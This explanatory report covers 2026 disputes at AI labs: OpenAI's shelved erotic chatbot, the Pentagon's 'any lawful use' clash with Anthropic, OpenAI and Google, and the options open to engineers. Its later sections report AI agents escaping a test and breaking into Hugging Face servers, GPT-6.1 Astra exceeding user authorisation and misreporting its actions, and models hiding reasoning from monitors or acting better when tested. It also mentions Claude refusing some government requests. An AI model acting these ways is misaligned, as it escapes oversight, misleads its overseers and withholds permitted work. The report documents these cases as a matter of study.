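Ryan Beiermeister was the vice president in charge of product policy, the team that writes the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. She told colleagues she opposed the erotic feature. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence. TechSpot reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination.

Beiermeister told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that her dismissal was related to concerns she had raised at the company, according to Futurism.

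The public evidence isn't enough to determine which account is right. Her opposition and her dismissal came within a few months of each other, which raises the question of a connection but doesn't show one. Nobody has published the complaint or the findings of any investigation.

Her opposition did not stop the feature, which OpenAI was still preparing to launch two months after dismissing her. Her dismissal also removed one of the plan's most senior critics inside the company. Even if OpenAI's account of the dismissal is accurate, other employees had no way to check it, and this may have made them more reluctant to object. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 led to a similar dispute.

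### From postponement to an indefinite halt

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. On 9 March it postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent. It said it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that getting the experience right would take more time. Later that month, the Journal published its account of the council's objections and reported that OpenAI hoped to launch in about a month.

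Instead, on 25 March, the Financial Times reported that the project was on hold indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed it. The company said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. It also said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

### Why OpenAI stopped

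OpenAI's stated reason, the lack of research, closely matches the advisers' worry about dependence. But the research was just as thin in October, when Altman announced the feature, and in January, when OpenAI told the council it would go ahead. Something else must have made that lack matter more by March.

Technical problems explain the earlier delays fairly well. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, then had to make them produce it reliably. When engineers used training data with sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). These problems explain the indefinite halt less well, because OpenAI could have kept working on them if it still wanted the product.

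Two people told the Financial Times that some investors saw little reason to risk OpenAI's reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Investors had recently seen Grok, a chatbot from OpenAI's competitor xAI, produce fake sexual images of real people, including children. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly before the end of 2026, and had told investors that the lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business.

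In the same week, OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. Executives wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. Since OpenAI was also cutting projects unrelated to erotica, it might have shelved the erotic chatbot even if nobody had objected on ethical grounds.

However, cost-cutting is a weaker explanation for dropping the erotic chatbot than for dropping Sora. Sora used enormous amounts of computing power for little revenue, whereas erotic text should cost roughly as much to generate as any other text. The feature still needed engineers' time, but Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal. The risk to OpenAI's reputation also helps explain the decision.

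Employees and advisers probably had their influence here. Some employees questioned whether the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and the company debated internally whether to scrap it altogether. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their decision to leave, and that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Internal resistance and investors' criticism were reportedly decisive, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, while according to The Next Web the investors may have mattered most.

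The advisers' objection had little visible effect while it was private. Once the Journal printed it, a launch became riskier, because if a user had died after an erotic relationship with ChatGPT, the family's lawyers could have pointed to a unanimous warning from the company's own experts. The halt came within weeks of the Journal's report, but also in the same week that OpenAI closed Sora, so the timing doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

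The evidence best supports a combination of business and ethical causes. The retreat from side projects and the investors' doubts explain why OpenAI stopped in March, and the objections from employees and advisers help explain why the feature looked so risky. The ethical objections deserve credit, but they had not been enough to stop OpenAI in January, and they probably would not have stopped a product that investors were keen on.

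### Whether anyone invoked a code

There is no public sign that anyone cited the ACM Code, the IEEE Code or any other professional code. The employees appealed to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" (OpenAI, 2026). A mission statement can serve as a company code, but this one is much vaguer than the list of forbidden applications Google published in 2018, and its wording doesn't establish whether erotica is allowed.

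Altman also cited the mission when he defended the feature in October, writing that giving people a lot of freedom in how they used AI was an important part of it. Employees who objected and their chief executive could therefore both reasonably appeal to the mission. The draft rules of 2024 were more specific, but they had left the question open.

### Still on hold

The halt has lasted just over eight months. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported on 6 September that there was no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica still applied. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the feature between then and early December. It has not promised to abandon the idea, and it could end its "long-term" research programme whenever it decides it knows enough.

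In August 2026 OpenAI put its age check to a more cautious use and began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. The age check can still mistake a teenager for an adult, but that teenager now gets the ordinary ChatGPT, without the erotic feature. In October, Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, had tested the teen version, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk.

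OpenAI's decision to shelve its erotic chatbot did little to limit what a determined adult could find, because plenty of substitutes were available throughout. Companies had been selling sexual AI content since the generative AI boom began in 2022, as Fortune (2025) noted when Altman announced his plan. Most were small, but xAI had offered Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, in its Grok app since July 2025. Character.AI had also offered romantic chatbots for years.

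Shelving the chatbot probably made more difference to people who would not have looked for one elsewhere. Tens of millions of teenagers already had ChatGPT on their phones, often for homework, and some would have tried an erotic mode simply because it was there. Now they have to find another product and get past its age check, if it has one.

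## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to drop their own limits on what the military could do with their models. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a risk to national security. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon the same day, a month before it shelved its erotic chatbot, and later renegotiated parts of the contract. Google signed in April, although more than 600 employees had asked it not to.

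### What "any lawful use" allows

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Suppliers had 180 days to accept it. The clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, and the supplier can't add limits of its own.

Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can legally buy personal data from brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. For example, an agency that bought the location records of a million phones could use a language model to write a profile of every owner, including where they worship and which protests they attended, while a team of analysts could closely study only a few hundred of them.

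Pentagon policy restricts autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. The limits that remain under an "any lawful use" clause therefore depend partly on the customer's own rules.

A supplier can limit how customers use its model by training it to refuse certain tasks, running a filter that blocks them, or writing limits into the contract and trusting the customer to comply. Anthropic relied on the contract for the two limits that caused the dispute. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, its AI model, or shut down a copy that the Pentagon was already using, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike on the Iranian school. A contractual limit is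 much weaker than a technical one, but it is still worth having because officials and lawyers inside the Pentagon can cite it.

### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without adequate human control. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret clearance while those prohibitions were in force.

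In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. An AI company knows its own product better than anyone, so it can speak with authority about reliability, but it has no special authority on what the law ought to say.

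Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the other that it is essential.

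Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

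Anthropic's leaders made the decision to refuse. No public evidence suggests that a staff protest forced it or that anyone cited the ACM or IEEE codes. Employees may have influenced it less visibly, because Anthropic recruits people who care about AI safety and would have had trouble explaining to them why it gave in. But the company wrote the limits itself, so the refusal is an example of the influence of a company code rather than a professional one. In its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Google's reviewers had never made Google accept a loss that large.

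The Pentagon did not go without AI. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break, and xAI accepted the clause too.

### Two lawsuits and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. It won the first case and lost the second.

The law at issue in the California case covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or otherwise subverting a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that description. The government had by then largely abandoned its initial argument that the company might tamper with Claude during a military operation, and the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to models once the Pentagon had installed them. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the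 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and held that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The second case concerned a broader law from 2018. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product so that it fails to function. The majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic can't alter an installed copy of Claude, but it trains the new versions that the Pentagon will need. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the military considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label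 Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

That fear had some basis. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one known and fairly innocent case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

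The Pentagon was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the conversation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term, which the court did not regard as a free speech matter. The appeals court's view makes it riskier for companies to keep ethical limits, because a refusal alone could then lead to a designation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law targets deceptive and subversive acts, and was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of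 its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in defence work.

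### OpenAI signs, then changes the text

OpenAI had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's two limits. When it signed with the Pentagon on 27 February, it maintained that its own contract protected those limits. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but independent analysts also found wide loopholes in the contract language that OpenAI published.

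Nolan reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

OpenAI announced the new wording on 2 March. The original text had allowed all lawful purposes and mostly tied its surveillance limit to existing law. Under the addition, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from commercial suppliers. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its models under the contract without a further amendment.

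The new text still has weaknesses. An agency that collected information on Americans while looking for something else could argue that it had not done so "intentionally". The additions covered surveillance but set no comparable new limit on autonomous weapons. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that other passages might undermine the assurances.

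Even so, this is the only one of the three disputes in which public pressure is known to have changed a contract's wording, and the change took three days. The boycott probably helped a great deal, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the same public that was angry about the deal, and customers can switch to another chatbot in minutes. It is hard to tell how much the employees added. Unlike Google's employees with Maven, they did not get their company to leave the contract.

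### The promises Google had already dropped

Google entered these negotiations with fewer written commitments than it once had. When DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge not to build, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, or help others do so. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and the Google engineer Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed it personally.

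On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing Google's revised AI Principles, which dropped the prohibitions on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. Google would instead judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Hassabis defended the change by saying that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. He also said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with removing the two prohibitions.

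The old prohibitions might not have stopped the Pentagon contract. They covered weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, while Gemini, Google's family of AI models, is a general-purpose product. But a written prohibition would have given reviewers a reason to demand binding terms, and it would have given employees a text to quote.

Google's contract became public in late April 2026. It states that Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people don't adequately supervise, and that it "should not be used" for either. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Bullock added that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that prevented the government from doing something lawful. He saw no such duty in the published part of OpenAI's contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher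 at Cambridge, said that on the available evidence Google's terms were "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent that contract. The account below is his, and others at Google might tell it differently.

Turner's campaign began after officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people in January 2026. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. In late February he turned to the Pentagon's demands. He doubted that the usual methods would work, because Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement and he thought executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and even mass resignations.

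Turner instead decided to look for people Google could not do without. He thought the company would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few stars. Ten of those, or even one, might be enough. A small group would also be harder to break up. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer some of them huge bonuses to stay, and the rest would lose confidence. He settled on Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project, had publicly criticised the immigration killings and had signed the 2018 weapons pledge.

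Turner still used a petition, though it wasn't his main tactic. He wrote about the Pentagon's demands in an internal discussion channel, noted who reacted with a heart, and contacted those people privately. About 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division signed a letter asking Dean to oppose any deal without limits, which was meant to show him that he would have support.

In March, Dean and other Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. This was bold for a senior executive whose company had stayed silent. Turner took it as a sign that Dean might go further, and wanted him to have a specific demand ready if he did.

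He therefore took time off to write a 25-page proposal, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. It would have banned targeting people without human control and untargeted profiling of populations, while allowing uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would have chosen a seven-member review body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud division. A review could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled the body, but they would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff. That would have been an improvement on the committee that reviewed Bard, whose objections became public only through leaks.

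Google never properly considered the proposal. Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal straight to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Google signed the Pentagon contract a few weeks later. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalls finding out from a group chat at 11.45 p.m., because Google had not announced it to its staff.

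He had no more success outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, agreed to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to Turner, the association never issued the statement or held a promised poll of its members.

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have produced at least one binding term. He may be right, but Dean could also have made the threat and failed, especially if the Pentagon refused to accept any limits. Turner himself thinks the Pentagon would have rejected the proposal he made, in which case Google would have had to give up the contract.

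So the theory that a few irreplaceable people matter more than hundreds remains untested. There is some evidence that such people exist, as Google's deal to bring back Character.AI's founders suggests that the company will pay very large sums for certain researchers. But people like that also have the most to lose and the closest ties to management. Most of them never agreed to be part of anyone's plan, and a strategy that relies on one person fails if that person refuses.

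Dean left Google in August 2026, more than three months after it signed the contract. Nobody has publicly linked his departure to the deal, and Google is not known to have changed the terms since.

### Letters and resignations

Just before the contract became public, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that the total had reached about a thousand. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

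About 4,000 people had signed the Maven letter, when Google was much smaller. The signatories of the new letter were well under 1% of Google's workforce. However, some employees had not heard about the new letter or even the contract, so we can't infer that everyone who didn't sign approved.

Few people are known to have left over the contract, though others may have done so quietly. Turner resigned on 9 June without another job lined up. He knew of one other person who had quit over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who wrote that management had lost its "moral compass". In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned over Google's contracts with the United States and Israel. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, and stopped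 working the day after the Pentagon contract became known, using sick leave and holiday. The known resignations were too few and too spread out to disrupt Gemini, and the contract stayed in place.

### Why the methods of 2018 failed

Several things had changed since Maven, and they probably didn't matter equally. Google's deletion of its weapons pledge in February 2025 was important mainly as a sign that executives had already decided to do this kind of work. In 2018 the company was still unsure about military contracts, so a protest could tip the decision. The lack of a pledge was itself a smaller obstacle, since employees had none in 2018 either and won one by protesting.

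Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said layoffs and tighter control of internal communication had made a large protest harder to organise. The DeepMind researcher added that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry, which weakened employees further because threatening to resign is less effective when a company is already looking for people to dismiss.

Google's rivals had also signed first. The Pentagon could have replaced Google in 2018 too, when more than a dozen companies were ready to take over Maven. But by April 2026 Google's main competitors had accepted the same clause, so it could present the terms as normal for the industry. OpenAI had drawn most of the public anger two months earlier, and the researcher thought Google was hoping that people had moved on.

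The most important difference from the Maven dispute is fear of retaliation. After Google left Maven, Pentagon officials worried about winning over AI experts and commissioned a set of ethical principles. After Anthropic refused the new clause, the government tried to cut it off from every military contractor. Google had more to lose than Anthropic in some respects, since it held many government contracts and was fighting the Justice Department over its monopolies. Turner warned colleagues about this risk in a memo, while senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal.

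No Google executive has said that fear decided the matter, and the company had its own reason to want the work, having spent years rebuilding its defence business. But the government's treatment of Anthropic made refusing riskier. In 2018 refusing meant losing one contract, and employees could cause enough trouble that keeping it was not worthwhile. By April 2026 refusing could endanger a large part of the business, a risk that a thousand signatures could not outweigh.

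OpenAI's case shows that pressure could still work. OpenAI changed its contract when customers backed the employees with a boycott, and the Pentagon accepted the changes. The protest at Google had no such boycott behind it, and most Google users have no payment they could easily withhold.

### The drone contest and the Pentagon's doubts

Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest in February 2026 also suggests that engineers' ethics still had some effect at the company. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, although the official reason was a lack of resources. Other companies stayed in, so the contest went on without Google.

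Google's withdrawal and its classified contract are less contradictory than they look. A review committee can recognise a drone swarm as a military project and reject it. Under an "any lawful use" clause, Google supplies a general-purpose model to a classified network and doesn't learn what the military does with it, so the committee can review the contract once but never the individual uses. The clause therefore removes much of the committee's job, even if the committee keeps all its formal powers.

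Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had also entered the drone contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. The two positions could be consistent, since a person can direct a swarm and approve its attacks, but the entry shows that Anthropic's limits were narrow. On this project, Google's reviewers were more cautious than Anthropic, even though Anthropic became famous for refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use.

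The second piece of evidence is a New York Times report in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven. The court brief that Dean and others signed had added to their concern that Google might back out again. Turner had recruited Dean and nearly half of the DeepMind employees who signed, so he may deserve some credit for the officials' hesitation.

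The Pentagon was still taking account of the Maven protest eight years later. Its doubts about Google may partly explain why Google signed about two months after OpenAI, but they did the protesters little lasting good once the Pentagon decided to go ahead. They could even have made the contract worse, because a customer that expects a supplier to waver has good reason to deny it a veto and require it to adjust its safeguards on request. That is conjecture, since neither side has published the negotiations.

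### Who should decide what the military may do?

Many people who support the Pentagon's position object to a company making the decision, even though they don't want autonomous weapons or mass surveillance themselves. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a department's budget or change the law, but nobody elected Amodei or the engineers at DeepMind. The appeals court's majority also held that balancing the risks of a new technology was a job for the president and the defence secretary. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

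Michael said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. A commander facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company's approval. A general right for suppliers to restrict government would also apply to a company that opposed arming Ukraine or objected to enforcing civil rights law. People who admire Anthropic's limits might feel differently about limits set by such a company.

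The first reply is that declining to sell something is different from commanding the army. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon replace it, and Lin found no evidence that it had wanted any operational role beyond its usage limits. The Pentagon bought from OpenAI instead. This reply is convincing as long as good substitutes exist. It would be weaker if the military depended on a model that only one company could make, because that company's refusal would work much more like a veto.

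The appeal to accountability also depends on voters and legislators knowing what is happening. They can't judge a classified use that nobody tells them about, and Congress has not written rules for most of what AI now makes possible. When no law covers a practice, it may be lawful because elected representatives considered it and allowed it, or because they never thought about it.

Engineers have a stronger claim to be heard on reliability than on policy. If a model's makers say it can't yet distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough to act alone, the Pentagon would be foolish to treat that as a political objection. It might still decide to take the risk, and the makers might still decline to help. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare rested largely on this kind of argument. Its limit on surveillance depended more on a political judgement, though one that many Americans would share.

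On balance, the government has the better case on who should direct the military, but that doesn't oblige every company to sell on whatever terms the government sets. Punishing a company for refusing is harder to defend than buying from another, because it discourages suppliers from being honest about what their products shouldn't do. Congress could remove much of the conflict by putting limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. An "any lawful use" clause would then include those limits, whichever company supplied the model.

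## What one engineer can do inside a frontier lab

Anthropic's leaders could refuse the Pentagon's terms because they ran the company. A lower-ranking engineer who thinks a model is unsafe can raise the concern internally, refuse to work on the model, resign, or disclose the danger to outsiders. These options all depend on someone more powerful taking notice. Until 2024, an OpenAI employee who left and then criticised the company also risked losing shares they had already earned.

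### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its models became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage it. Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for past work.

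Reporters published the terms in May 2024. Within about a week, Altman had apologised and OpenAI had begun telling former employees that it would not enforce them. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose the agreements, but OpenAI had used them for years, so the press coverage best explains why it dropped them that month.

In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board and to regulators, and not to punish people who went public after those channels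 had failed.

The signatories' demands were about employment. They did not ask any company to withhold or change a model, and there is no public evidence that the letter led one to do so. OpenAI had released GPT-4o a few days before the exit terms became news, and the dispute did not affect it. The new terms may still matter for safety if a former employee who is free to talk gives a regulator reason to intervene, but no such case is publicly known.

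### Raising a concern internally

On paper, raising a concern internally is the least risky option for an engineer. OpenAI published a policy later in 2024 that lets staff report concerns anonymously and forbids retaliation. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy and promised that non-disparagement agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns. The labs don't appear to publish how many reports they receive or how often a report changes a model.

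Reporting channels work best when someone has broken a rule. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous even though it has passed every required test has no breach to report, and has to persuade a manager or the board. Safety researchers often need to talk to experts outside the company, and the limits on that can be unclear.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three employees who worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its AI agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

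OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

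Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

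Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to a news site about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

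Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has good reasons to protect confidential information, but it could also have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose work had become inconvenient. The investigation's findings and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who made similar mistakes would help settle this, but neither is public. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. If so, he may have broken a rule that had not been clearly stated.

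The dismissals probably made other employees more cautious, whatever the real reason for them. The three researchers asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and to keep a promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI said it had not abandoned that commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). Nobody has shown that the letter or the dismissals changed a model.

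### GPT-6.1 Astra and the release standard

On 28 September, just before the dismissals became public, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

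OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within what a user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported its own actions. For example, an AI agent asked to edit one file would fail the first if it also changed three others, and the second if it then told the user it had edited only one.

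OpenAI cancelled a new AI model after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. This is one of the best cases of staff concerns stopping a model at a frontier lab. No researcher is known to have resigned or leaked anything to get the model cancelled. Testing it was part of the researchers' job, and the company had a standard for judging the results, so they didn't have to convince executives from scratch that the model's behaviour mattered.

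In 2023, Google's reviewers also judged that Bard was not ready, but Google launched it anyway. OpenAI may have acted differently because it had less to lose by waiting. It already had the previous model on the market, and it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned. The Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed the company two months earlier, so releasing a model that was worse at staying within its authority would have been hard to defend. The case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would keep to its standard if a competitor were about to take its customers.

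A release standard is also only as good as the tests behind it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. If a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a good score is weak evidence of safety. The judgement of the people who work with the model every day then matters more, because they may notice problems the tests miss.

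More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources were anonymous and may be more worried than their colleagues, so Mills's report can't show what share of staff agree.

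One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. An engineer who objected to a release might count that as a success, but much of the danger would remain, since an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. A lab would need standards for when it may train a model and let its own staff use it, as well as for when it may sell it.

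### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

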